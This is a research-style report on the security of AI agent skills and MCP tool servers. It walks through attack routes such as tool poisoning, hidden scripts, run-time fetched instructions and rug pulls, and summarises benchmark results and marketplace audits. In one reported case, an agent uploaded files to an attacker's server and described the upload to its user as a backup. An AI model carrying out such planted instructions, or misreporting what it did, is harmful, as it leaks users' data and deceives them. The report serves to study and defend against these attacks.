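# Security of AI agent skills and tool servers: behavioural audits, trust indicators and the comparison with web security

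## What agent skills and tool servers are, and how they can harm a user

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks for a user, such as opening files, running terminal commands, sending email or browsing the web. The application that runs the agent, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, is called its host. Agents gain new abilities from add-ons, which anyone may write and publish. These add-ons, called components in this report, are either skills or tool servers. A skill is a folder with a plain-text instruction file, and often scripts, that the agent loads to learn a task. A tool server is a program, on the user's own machine or on the internet, that offers functions the agent can call, such as searching a database or creating a calendar entry.

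Tool servers came before skills. They communicate with hosts through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so they are also called MCP servers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the protocol on 25 November 2024. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Anthropic, 2024) explained that every new data source had needed its own custom connector, and that a common standard would remove that need. Anthropic introduced the skill format on 16 October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), and on 18 December it became an open standard for other makers' agents. The format spread quickly, and in July 2026 Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *@SKILLS*, counted 56,804 public skills in 1,133 repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub.

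### From the marketplace to the agent's first action

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants her agent to check the forecast before it schedules outdoor work. She searches a marketplace (a public registry of components) and installs a weather tool with a tidy page and a plausible name. The tool returns correct forecasts, but it also reads the file on her machine that stores the access keys to her company's cloud account and sends the contents to the tool's publisher.

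The marketplace page will not help the user much. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) found that the MCP registry requires publishers to prove only that they own a GitHub repository or a web domain. They can list a server without a code review or malware scan. The paper gives the example of Slack, the messaging service. Slack had no official server at the time, but PyPI, the public index of Python packages, carried two packages whose names suggested an official Slack server.

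Suppose that the weather tool is a tool server. Events then run in this order:

1. The developer adds it to her host's settings, either as a command that starts a program on her machine or as the web address of a remote service. Some hosts reduce this to one click, and a Model Context Protocol proposal on client security warned that such a click can execute commands the user never sees.
2. The host creates a client, a connector that talks to exactly one server, and the client requests the server's list of tools.
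3. The server returns, for each tool, a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs. The tool description states what the tool does and when to use it.
4. The host puts this material into the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it produces its next step.
5. The developer asks about Thursday. The model matches her request to a description and picks the weather tool by itself. The Model Context Protocol documentation has the term "model-controlled" for this, and recommends that a person always have the chance to refuse a call.
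6. The client sends the call, the server runs its code, and the reply goes back into the context, where the model reads it and carries on.

A skill has no server to contact, so the developer only has to copy a folder. The folder contains an instruction file, SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description. *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) describes how a skill's contents reach the model in stages. At the start of every session, the host loads only the name and description of each installed skill, which take up about a hundred tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a request seems to fit a skill, the model reads the body of its SKILL.md. It opens further documents or runs bundled scripts only if the body refers to them and the task requires them.

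When a model runs a skill's script, normally only the script's output enters the context. For example, a script in Anthropic's skill for PDF forms extracts a document's fields without loading either the script or the document into the context. This saves tokens, but it also means that the model usually has not read the code it runs.

### The two powers that installation grants

By the end of either path the publisher has gained two powers: to put text into the model's context, and to run code.

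The familiar danger is that skills and tool servers can run harmful code. The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) classes tools as "arbitrary code execution" and states that the protocol cannot itself enforce its consent and privacy rules, so hosts have to. The host launches a local server as a process, and the protocol's documentation notes that the server may run with the same privileges as the host. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that servers often run with the user's rights, which lets a malicious server open any credential the user can. Scripts in a skill run with the agent's permissions. A remote server is more confined because its code runs on the publisher's computer and cannot touch the user's disk, but it still receives whatever the agent sends and holds any account access the user has granted.

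The risk from the text is easier to underestimate. Text acts through the agent that reads it, which has a terminal, a file reader and perhaps a mailbox. A sentence that gets the model to use these can do what a script would, without any code for a scanner to find. A skill that consists of one text file can therefore reach the credentials through the agent, and so can a remote server with no direct access to the disk.

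### Why a legitimate skill and an attack look alike

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input to make the model follow the text's author instead of its user. An honest skill is also text by a third party that enters the same context, and its whole purpose is to direct what the model does.

Harmless skills can also have the same commanding tone as malicious ones. A model uses a skill without being asked only if it matches a request to the skill's short description, so developers compete to have their skills chosen. Yin and colleagues found legitimate descriptions full of orders, such as to read the skill before opening the file and not to skip it because the task looks simple. The main skill of the payments company Stripe contains roughly 150 words of this sort. Yin and colleagues, who were arguing for a rival way of distributing skills, treated the habit as a waste of tokens. It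 is worse for security, because commands to the model, even urgent ones, are now ordinary in harmless components and cannot serve as a sign of attack.

Whether an instruction is legitimate or malicious depends on whether it fits the job the user wanted done. For example, a backup skill can properly tell an agent to copy a settings file to a remote server, but the same sentence in a weather skill would be theft. As a result, agents cannot reliably distinguish legitimate operational information from malicious instructions, as Errico and colleagues state. Shen and colleagues trace this weakness to the protocol, which enforces no boundary between instructions and data.

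Shen and colleagues propose removing imperative sentences from tool descriptions as a partial defence. This could work for servers, whose descriptions only need to explain what the tools do, but it cannot work for skills, which consist almost entirely of instructions. Destefanis instead advises users to check every file, script and link against the skill's stated purpose, which requires judgement about behaviour. A model may judge correctly when the attack is crude. Experimenters measure how reliably it does so using the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent carried out the attacker's aim.

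### Routes to harm

MCP-38, a taxonomy that Shen and colleagues published in March 2026, is the fullest catalogue of server-side threats. They examined each element of the protocol for what an adversary could control, inject, forge or exhaust. They then compared the results with existing security frameworks and dropped candidates for which they found no demonstrated attack, which left 38 threats. They grouped these by the kind of remedy needed into five categories: poisoned text, broken boundaries between instructions and data, missing proof of identity, weak access control, and leakage or waste of resources.

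The number 38 measures the range of threats, not how common or damaging each one is. The evidence for the entries is also uneven. A disclosed software flaw supports the entry on command injection, but the only source the table gives for consent fatigue, where users approve requests without reading them, is another framework. Several entries are long-standing web vulnerabilities that also occur in MCP servers. Five routes to harm matter for someone who installs a stranger's component, and the weather tool could cause harm through any of them.

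Tool poisoning is prompt injection through a tool's description. The weather server's description explains forecasts, then adds an instruction to read the credentials file first. The server's program may contain no malicious code, because it is the agent that reads the file. The description is free text that the protocol does not validate, and Shen and colleagues point out that the input specification also has description fields, which can be used for the same attack.

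A tool's description can also affect how the agent uses another server's tools. Suppose the developer has also installed her company's email server, and the weather tool's description includes an instruction to always copy messages to a certain address. The agent can follow that instruction without ever calling the weather tool, even though nothing is wrong with the email server. Under the Model Context Protocol's architecture, servers should not be able to "see into" one another, and they do not read each other's data. But the host puts all their descriptions into one context, where text from one server can influence how the agent uses the others. MCP-38 lists a related attack, in which a malicious server registers a tool under a trusted tool's name. This is possible because the protocol's documentation requires tool names to be unique only within a single server. It advises hosts to tell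 duplicates apart by adding a prefix.

An attacker who bundles harmful code doesn't need to persuade the model to do anything. The script that fetches the forecast also reads the keys and sends them to the attacker. This is ordinary malware distributed in a new way. Errico and colleagues mention a real case, in which an unofficial server for the email service Postmark silently copied all outgoing mail to attackers.

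Harmful instructions can also come from outside the skill's folder at run time. For example, the weather skill could send the agent to a web page for the latest regional guidance, and that page could contain the harmful instruction. Anyone inspecting the folder would find the link but not the instruction. The attacker may not be the skill's publisher, since anyone who gains control of the page can change what it tells the agent to do. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* describes a similar case, in which a coding agent fetched poisoned documentation and followed the instructions hidden in it.

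Finally, a tool can change after the user has approved it, which the field calls a rug pull. The weather tool behaves well for months, collects users and good reviews, and then starts to do harm. If the tool runs on a remote server, this can happen without the user installing an update. The Model Context Protocol documentation allows a server's list of tools to change and lets the server notify the host when it does. However, Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, cites a finding by Elastic Security Labs that most clients in 2025 did not ask the user to approve the tool again after a change. In that case, the developer has consented only to the old description. Shen and colleagues add that MCP gives a client no way to verify that a tool is still the one its user authorised.

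An attack can combine these routes. A rug pull is defined by when the change happens, and it may deliver poisoned text or bad code. If a skill fetches a page at run time, what the skill does can change after approval even if its folder does not.

### What an inspector can see

The two kinds of component are opaque in different places, and a local server differs again from a remote one.

| | Skill | Local tool server | Remote tool server |
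|---|---|---|---|
| Readable before installation | All text and scripts in the folder | The program, if the publisher releases its source, and the tool descriptions | The tool descriptions only |
| Recordable while it works | The moment of loading, and what the agent does afterwards | Calls and replies | Calls and replies |
| How changes arrive | Someone updates the folder, or a linked page changes | With a new version, automatically if the host always fetches the latest | Whenever the publisher chooses |

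An analysis by the vendor Noma Security, reported by Help Net Security, stresses the middle row. Defenders can log what an agent sends to a server's tool and what the tool returns. They can also log when an agent loads a skill, but the skill then affects the agent's actions through the model's reasoning. If a file is deleted, they may only be able to guess which instruction, in which skill, led to the deletion. Noma concludes that most organisations govern tool calls, which they can observe, but not the influence of skills.

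That is a fair description of run time, but before installation a skill is easier to inspect than a remote server. A patient reader can read the whole skill, while nobody outside the publisher's company can read the server's code. The logs are also less dependable than Noma's contrast suggests, because they cover only traffic between client and server. If the weather tool is a local program that opens the credentials file directly and sends it over its own network connection, the log will show only a question about Thursday's weather and a forecast of rain. There may also be no log at all. Shen and colleagues list the lack of a built-in audit trail as a separate threat, and the Model Context Protocol documentation only recommends that clients record tool use.

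According to Noma, skills are somewhat resistant to rug pulls because they are usually static files that someone has to update by hand. Skills that fetch outside content are an exception, and Destefanis singles them out as a particular concern.

### Three questions about the weather tool

Before she clicks anything on the weather tool's page, the developer could ask who published the tool, what it does, and what it is able to do. Each question has its own set of defences, and these sets fail in different ways.

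Provenance is evidence of who published a component and that nobody has altered it since. It would help protect the user against an impostor, such as a package that falsely claims to come from Slack, and against a tampered copy of a good tool. It would not help if a thief published a malicious weather tool under his own account and signed it correctly. According to Shen and colleagues, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not require cryptographic proof of a server's identity, and trust depends on the server's web address or its location on disk. Under the MCP specification, hosts should distrust descriptions of a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server, but someone else has to work out which servers to trust.

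To learn what the tool does, she needs a behavioural audit, which checks whether a component does what it is described as doing and nothing else. An auditor might read the files or run the component and watch what happens. Anthropic recommends that users read through any skill from a less trusted source themselves, with particular attention to code dependencies, bundled files and instructions to contact outside servers. An audit can find the theft in the weather example, but checking only whether the tool reads credentials is not enough, because many legitimate weather services require an access key that the tool must read. The auditor has to notice that this tool reads a different key. An audit that flags every component that touches a secret will wrongly flag a large share of harmless components (a high false-positive rate), and users will soon learn to ignore it.

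Skills are also difficult to audit because, as Destefanis puts it, a skill is inert text until a model reads it. An auditor can only test the skill with a particular model on a particular task, and the results vary from run to run. A clean result with one model is weak evidence about another. If the auditor signs a statement that a given version passed, that statement is a behavioural certificate. It covers only that version, and the publisher of a remote server can replace the version without changing the server's address.

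Runtime enforcement limits what a component can reach or send while it runs, regardless of its reputation or its publisher's honesty. A weather tool needs access to one network address and none of the developer's files. If her system enforces those limits, the tool's attempt to read the cloud keys fails, even after a rug pull. Noma similarly advises defenders to restrict what a manipulated agent could do, according to Help Net Security, because they cannot vet every skill or guarantee every server. It recommends fewer tools, human approval for irreversible actions, and narrow credentials that expire.

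Such limits have to cover the agent as well as the component. Confining the weather server's process does not stop a poisoned description from getting the agent to open the credentials file with the agent's own file reader. Limits also don't prevent harm from actions the user has allowed. For example, an agent with permission to send email can send a copy to the wrong person.

A trust indicator is a badge, label, score or warning that tells someone how far to trust a component. It adds no evidence of its own, so its value depends on what the check behind it covered. A "verified publisher" badge on the weather tool could correctly identify the publisher without revealing the theft of the keys. Errico and colleagues suspect that users already mistake a listing in the registry for a sign that someone has vetted the code, though they offer no user study to show it. The padlock that browsers put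 beside encrypted connections invited a similar confusion. Browsers had a person in front of the screen, but an agent in an unattended deployment does not, so a badge or warning has no effect there unless the host or the agent acts on it.

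## Laboratory experiments with malicious skills and servers

To measure how often an agent goes along with a harmful component, researchers plant one in a test environment, give the agent an ordinary task and check what it does. In the first version of the paper *SkillJect* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, February 2026), agents carried out the attacker's aim in 95.1% of trials when the attack was disguised and in 10.9% when the skill stated the harmful command openly.

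### Open commands and disguised ones

Jia and colleagues assembled 50 skills of the kind developers use, such as file converters and code checkers, and wrote a task for each that would lead an agent to use it. The attacks had four aims: to leak secrets, to gain higher privileges on the machine, to alter or delete the user's files, and to plant what they call a backdoor, which in this test could mean just showing the user a malicious link. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an isolated container with four different models. They tested each model on 200 combinations of skill and aim for each kind of attack.

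In the open attack, the skill's instruction file contained the harmful command. In the disguised attack, the harmful operation was in a script in the skill's folder, and the instruction file only told the agent to run that script as part of the job. A language model wrote this instruction. A second program checked the record of the agent's actions, and if the agent had ignored or refused the instruction, the model rewrote it and tried again. A trial counted as a success only if the agent ran the script and the harm followed, for example if a stolen file reached the researchers' server.

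| Model behind Claude Code | Open command | Disguised attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.0% | 97.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 10.0% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 10.0% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.5% | 88.5% |

The open command succeeded only at creating backdoors and failed every time for the other three aims. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 5.0% success rate was ten backdoors in 200 trials.

The two attacks differ in where they place the harmful content and in how many attempts the attacker gets. Jia and colleagues separated these effects in one setting, the theft of secrets from an agent running MiniMax-M2.1. The open command never worked. The disguised attack worked in 56% of trials when the program had a single try and in 98% when it could rewrite the attack. So the disguise accounts for slightly more than half of the gain, and the rewrites account for the rest.

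An attacker can realistically make repeated attempts, because he can test malicious skills on his own copy of an agent before publishing anything. He may not know which model his victims use, but backdoor skills tuned on GLM-4.7 also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding in 88% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 86% on MiniMax-M2.1 and 60% on GPT-5-mini.

### What training to refuse does not cover

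AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and the low figures for open commands suggest that this training works when the model can recognise the harm. Jia and colleagues describe a "safety paradox", in which a model trained heavily to reject bad commands may become more willing to follow documentation. Four models are too few to support that claim, and the disguised attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 about as often as against GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1, which were weaker against open commands.

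A simpler explanation is that a model usually runs a skill's script without reading it, so it has no chance to refuse. Its training may be sound and still have no effect.

Jia and colleagues tested something close to this in a later version of the paper. They added an instruction to the user's request to read every script before running it and refuse harmful ones. On GLM-4.7, the average attack success rate fell from 97.3% to 48.3%. For theft of secrets it fell from 98% to 10%, so the model usually recognised theft once it checked the scripts. For unauthorised changes to files it fell only from 98% to 77%. Legitimate administrative scripts also change files, so these attacks are harder to recognise.

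The later version also tests a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran the hidden script in 52.8% of trials after five rounds of rewriting, compared with 97.2% for GLM-4.7, 94.6% for MiniMax-M2.1 and 83.8% for GPT-5-mini. This version switched to 100 real skills and counted an attack as successful once the agent ran the script, whether or not harm followed. That looser count should raise the rates, so the drop from 97.5% for Sonnet 4.5 to 52.8% for Sonnet 4.6 probably reflects a real improvement, although the skills and the attack program also changed. Better-written instructions still helped the attack on Sonnet 4.6, raising the success rate from 26.7% to 48.9% in a separate comparison that kept the skills and hidden scripts the same.

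### When the harm is in plain text

Open commands are further from being a solved problem than *SkillJect* suggests, according to *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published the same month. *Skill-Inject* pairs malicious instructions with ordinary tasks across 23 skills, giving 202 pairs. In 76 of them, the instruction is one that no agent should ever follow, such as encrypting the user's documents, sending the passwords to the attacker and deleting the originals. In the other 126, whether the instruction is acceptable depends on the organisation's rules. One example is uploading a copy of each file to a backup server.

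The researchers ran models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each in its maker's coding agent. The table gives their results for the obviously harmful instructions. The first column is the success rate of a single run, and the second is the share of instructions that worked at least once when the researchers varied the skill, the task and the position of the text.

| Model | Single run | At least one success |
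|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 19.4% |

The second column uses a smaller set of 36 instructions and different judging models, so its figures can be compared with each other but not with those beside them.

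Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was tested in both studies, carried out 5.0% of the open attacks in *SkillJect* and 46.3% of the obviously harmful instructions in *Skill-Inject*. The most likely reason for the difference is that the *SkillJect* baseline was deliberately blunt, while the *Skill-Inject* instructions are worded as normal guidance even when their content is plainly destructive. Much of the gap between 10.9% and 95.1% therefore depends on how crude the baseline attack was. Refusal training evidently does not cover every command that a person would call explicitly harmful.

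Models also differ in how often they follow these instructions. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini did so eight times as often as Claude Haiku 4.5. Size is a poor guide to resistance, since Haiku is the smallest of the three Claude models and resisted best in single runs. GPT-5.2-Codex, the coding version of GPT-5.2, followed them more than twice as often as the general version.

The benchmark's best-known figure, an attack success rate of up to 80%, needs careful interpretation. It is closest to the 79.0% that Gemini 3 Flash reached on the context-dependent instructions when it had no rule about them. Schmotz and colleagues call this condition ambiguous, because an agent that uploads a backup as its skill directs may be doing what its user wants.

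They got a cleaner measure by adding a policy to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's request. Averaged over GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and a small GPT-5.1 model, the agents followed the context-dependent instructions in 46.8% of cases with no policy and in 26.1% when the policy flagged the action as a violation. When the policy expressly authorised the action, the rate was 43.1%, slightly lower than with no policy, although authorisation should have raised it. At least for these three models, the policy seems to have made the agents more cautious in general without getting them to apply the rule it contained.

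*Skill-Inject* also found that moving the harm from plain text into a script raised the success rate from 53.7% to 62.8% for obvious attacks and from 53.8% to 71.8% for context-dependent ones. (The paper's text reports an average increase of more than 30 percentage points, but its own table does not support that figure.) In many cases, the model had run the script without checking it. The effect is in the same direction as in *SkillJect* but far smaller, which fits the view that the blunt baseline and repeated rewriting accounted for much of the effect in *SkillJect*.

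Both benchmarks leave out the person who approves the agent's actions, but an earlier demonstration included one. In *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, published eight days after Anthropic introduced skills, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) altered Anthropic's own skill for editing presentations so that it sent every edited file to an outside server, presenting the upload as a backup. While editing a slide, Claude Code asked for permission to run Python commands. The user chose not to be asked again, and that approval then covered the upload. When it finished, the agent reported that it had made a backup.

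The same skill failed in Claude's web interface because Anthropic restricts which addresses that environment can contact. The researchers then changed the skill so that the agent showed the user a link containing a password from the slides. Opening the link would leak the password. They don't report the number of trials or a success rate, so the demonstration doesn't show how reliable the attack is.

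### Malicious servers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest experiment on tool servers, in *When MCP Servers Attack*. They classify attacks by the part of the server that carries them. A server can offer tools, resources (data such as files and logs) and prompts (ready-made requests that a user can select). Each has a description, code that runs and output that enters the model's context, which makes nine places for an attack. The server's own description, launch settings and start-up code bring the total to twelve. The launch settings include automatic updates, which can make a server harmful after approval.

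The researchers built one malicious server for each category and ran it 15 times against each combination of host and model, in a new conversation each time. The hosts were Claude Desktop, Cursor and an application they built with the open-source framework fast-agent. The models were GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. The study compares results between hosts and between models, without the blunt baseline used in *SkillJect*.

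Six of the twelve attacks succeeded in every trial on every combination tested. In five of these, the harmful part was in launch settings or code that the model had no chance to judge, so their success does not show a failure by the models. The hosts did not check whether a server's behaviour matched its description. The sixth attack put malicious content into a tool's output, and every model passed it on to the user.

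Results varied much more when the attack had to persuade the model. Tool poisoning succeeded against GPT-4o in every trial on fast-agent and in none on Cursor. To test whether the system prompt explained the difference, the researchers ran fast-agent with Cursor's prompt, and the success rate fell from 100% to 6.7%, or one trial in 15. But Cursor's prompt gave other models almost no protection. On Cursor, the attack succeeded in every trial against Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, and in 93.3% of trials against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

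The way a host passes text to the model also affected the results. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted misleading instructions in a resource in every trial on Claude Desktop, but in only 13.3% of trials on fast-agent. Claude Desktop passes the resource to the model as a text file, while fast-agent inserts it directly into the user's input, and further tests by Zhao and colleagues confirmed that this difference changes how the model interprets it. Success rates therefore apply to a model in a particular host, and the *SkillJect* figures above, which all come from Claude Code, might differ in other hosts.

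The models also differed in how often they chose a malicious source. When offered a resource with a persuasive description, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro selected it every time, Claude Sonnet 4 in 66.7% of trials and Claude Opus 4 in 53.3%. The o3 model selected it in only 13.3%, mostly choosing no resource and citing doubts about authenticity. But o3 was no safer in general, since attacks using poisoned tool descriptions succeeded against it in every trial.

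To see how much work such an attack takes, Zhao and colleagues wrote a generator that assembles servers from a stock of parts. Ten tools and ten resources can be combined in more than a million ways. Most of these combinations would repeat the same few attacks, so the number is a poor measure of the variety of threats. However, an attacker who loses one listing can use the generator to replace it with almost no effort.

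### From planted attacks to real skills

All the rates so far apply only after the user has installed a harmful component and, in the *SkillJect* trials, after the agent has also chosen to use it on a task written to bring it into play. They don't measure how many components in a marketplace are harmful. It is also unclear whether real attacks would succeed more or less often than those in the test sets. Schmotz and colleagues expect that an attacker who tailored the text to one task and one agent could exceed their benchmark's rates. But many real attackers will put in less effort than a program that rewrites its text after each failure, and approval prompts or network limits will hinder some attacks.

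Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, a study from September 2026, come closer to real use, because part of their test material is skills that people had actually published. They first looked for weak points in eleven open-source agents, among them the popular assistant OpenClaw. Their method has three steps:

1. They searched each agent's source code for routes by which text from a skill could reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command, opening a file or contacting a server. They found 1,566 routes.
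2. For each route, a language model wrote a plausible skill with a unique marker in it, and rewrote the skill if a first attempt failed.
3. They ran the agent and recorded a vulnerability only if the marker reached the operation by the expected route and a harmful effect followed.

This produced 104 vulnerabilities. Of these, 49 let an attacker run commands, 27 let an attacker read files and 22 let an attacker change them. The remaining six involved network requests and injected code.

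Wang and colleagues set a standard for when an agent that runs a command from an installed skill is only doing its job. Text from a skill may reach a sensitive operation if the agent has checked it for that operation, the user has consented to that kind of use, or the agent still has a record at that point that the text came from a skill. Their main tests used permissive settings with no approval step, which removed consent by design. The results for the eight agents with adjustable approval controls are more telling. Under the strictest settings that still let these agents run unattended, 31 of 89 vulnerabilities remained, because some routes bypassed the controls and the controls did not cover some operations.

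The researchers also pasted the text of the same skills into the user's message instead of installing them. Only 33 of the 104 attacks worked that way. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agents' design, since several agents instruct the model to find the matching skill and follow it. That is plausible. In the records, the agents took different routes or passed different inputs rather than refusing. But the comparison favours installed skills, because the 104 attacks were by definition ones that had already succeeded once when installed, while the pasted versions had no such head start. Agents also vary from run to run, so nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to chance without rerunning the installed versions.

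The team collected 633 real skills from two marketplaces and official repositories, and installed each on every agent that could use it. In 743 of 2,963 runs (25.1%), something distinctive from the skill, such as a file path or a command, reached a sensitive operation through one of the vulnerable routes.

This figure measures exposure, and Wang and colleagues state that they are not classifying the skills as malicious. A legitimate backup skill that names a folder would count if the agent then opened the folder by such a route. The figure is also a share of runs, not of skills, and every run began with a generic instruction rather than a request from someone who needed the skill. It therefore shows that ordinary skills regularly use the same routes an attacker would need, not that a quarter of published skills are dangerous.

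To check that the routes matter, the researchers made small malicious edits to copies of some of these skills. They turned 15 of them into complete attacks, with results such as stealing credentials and running commands of the attacker's choice. Because the researchers had selected the skills for this test, the 15 attacks can't be used to calculate a success rate.

Every run in the study used the same model, deepseek-v4-flash. The agents can therefore be compared with each other, but the results do not show how they would behave with a different model. None of the five papers tests the leading models of late 2026, and the older success rates cannot be assumed to hold for them, given the drop between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. A better model does not fix the missing checks that Wang and colleagues found, because the checks are missing from the agents' code.

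## What has been found in public marketplaces

Estimates of the share of published skills that are malicious differ more than seventyfold. In early 2026, one audit classed 11.9% of a marketplace's skills as malicious, while another, covering two other marketplaces, confirmed that 0.16% were malicious.

### Four counts

The 11.9% figure comes from Koi (2026), a company that sells security software. Koi checked every skill then on ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source assistant OpenClaw. An OpenClaw agent helped with the search, and a Koi researcher validated each finding.

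Snyk, another security company, examined ClawHub at about the same time. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026, *Technical Report*) ran Snyk's scanner over 3,984 skills and checked some of the flagged ones by hand. They also scanned the hundred most used skills on skills.sh, a marketplace owned by the cloud company Vercel.

The other two counts come mainly from university researchers. Both cover skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which index skills from GitHub. For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected skills in December 2025. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) returned to both sites a month later and ran the skills that looked suspicious. The two papers share a first author, whose affiliation in the December study is Quantstamp, a company that audits blockchain software.

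| Count | Marketplace and date | Skills examined | Skills counted | Share | Basis | From a security vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | ClawHub, early 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Malicious, validated by a researcher | Yes |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, February 2026 | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Malicious, confirmed by hand | Yes |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Malicious behaviour seen when run, then confirmed by two reviewers | No |
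| Liu, Wang and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, December 2025 | 31,132 | 1,619 | 5.2% | Automatic match with a high-severity pattern | One author at an audit firm |

The 5.2% counts suspicious skills, and the other three figures count confirmed malicious ones. A suspicious skill matches a pattern common among malicious skills. A skill is confirmed malicious once someone has examined it and concluded that its publisher intended harm. A skill is called vulnerable, rather than malicious, if its publisher meant no harm but somebody else could exploit a weakness in it.

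### Why the figures differ

The gap between 5.2% and 0.16% is mostly a difference of standards, since both studies drew on the same two sites a month apart.

Liu, Wang and colleagues used fixed rules and a language model to check skills against 14 patterns, whose severity they had graded in advance. They found that 26.1% of the skills matched at least one pattern. About half of those (12.8% of the total) matched only low-severity patterns, such as relying on outside software without requiring a specific version. The high-severity group, which the researchers describe as likely malicious, includes any skill that downloads and runs an outside script or reads stored credentials, although legitimate skills also do both.

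The reviewers then read the 87 skills that looked most dangerous and found clear signs of malice in 23. The rest could have been careless or malicious. The share of plainly malicious skills is probably lower among the other 1,500 or so high-severity skills, since those looked less dangerous. The 5.2% is therefore best read as the share of skills that warrant inspection.

Liu, Chen and colleagues used patterns to pick out 4,287 candidate skills, then ran each one in an isolated container with fake credentials. Monitoring recorded behaviour that warranted review in 762 cases, such as a connection that the skill's documentation didn't mention. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 and agreed that 157 were malicious. Most of the others were legitimate security tools, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences.

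The 0.16% figure is a minimum, as the researchers point out, because each run lasted at most 60 seconds and they did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. They also rechecked a tenth of the candidates they had not confirmed. In that sample, 1.9% were attacks they had missed, and 93.2% contained what they call dormant triggers, which had not gone off within the minute. If the sample is representative, there were about 80 more attacks, which would raise the share to 0.24%. If every dormant trigger concealed an attack, the share would be about 4%, but the researchers did not establish how many did.

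The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. The researchers treat the removals as independent confirmation that the skills were malicious, but the confirmation is weak because a registry loses almost nothing by removing a skill that a security team has called malware.

Koi and Snyk examined ClawHub at nearly the same time, but Koi found 341 malicious skills and Snyk found 76. Snyk's count is lower mainly because its reviewers did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state that 76 is not the total. If Koi's number is right, Snyk had confirmed fewer than a quarter of the malicious skills. Koi had an easier job because nearly all the malicious skills it found followed one template.

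That template also accounts for most of the gap between Koi's count and the university count. One campaign supplied 335 of Koi's 341 malicious skills. In the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues, one publisher supplied 85 of the 157, each imitating a different brand. Without these two mass uploaders, Koi's share falls from 11.9% to 0.24% (6 of 2,522) and the university share from 0.16% to 0.07% (72 of 98,295), which shrinks the difference from seventyfold to about threefold. The share of malicious listings therefore depends heavily on how many copies one attacker uploads, and copies take almost no effort to make. Leaving out the campaign skills doesn't give a truer rate, because they were real and users could have installed them.

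Larger surveys also found low shares. *MalSkills* (2026) covered about 150,000 skills in seven registries. Its detector flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious, or roughly 0.27% of the total. On current evidence, confirmed malicious skills make up well under 1% of a large registry, but a campaign can push the share in one marketplace above 10% for a few weeks. These figures will soon be out of date. When Liu, Chen and colleagues repeated their crawl later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills as in January.

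### Flawed skills reported as malicious

Snyk's scanner found at least one problem in 1,467 of the 3,984 skills it checked (36.8%) and at least one critical problem in 534 (13.4%). Some retellings wrongly describe all 1,467 as malicious.

The mistake began with Snyk (2026), which announced the study under a headline claiming "1467 Malicious Payloads" and prompt injection in 36% of skills. The article itself gives 76 confirmed malicious payloads, and its table shows prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub skills. The announcement also reports that 10.9% of ClawHub skills have secrets such as access keys written into them, but the technical report puts this at 0.7%. In the technical report, 10.9% is the figure for suspicious downloads, so someone may have copied it from the wrong row.

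Many of the 1,467 skills have flaws that are inherent in what they do. The most common finding on ClawHub, at 17.7%, was that a skill reads content from strangers, such as web pages or social media posts. A skill that summarises web pages has to do this. The risk is real because the pages could contain planted instructions, but the publisher has done nothing wrong.

A vulnerable skill can put more people at risk than a malicious one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The skill's instructions had the agent check every few hours for a new version of them and download it. They call this a potential back door because whoever runs Moltbook could use it to take over the agents of 1.5 million users, though they do not accuse the operator of doing so.

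*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) proposes measuring intent and capability separately. It cites Koc and colleagues, who noted that a skill with harmless content is still risky if it gives the agent too much authority. It also cites Nöther and colleagues, who found that most of 473 popular skills could be made to carry out a malicious action under some configuration. They deliberately searched for bad configurations, so their result does not show what happens when someone installs those skills with the usual settings.

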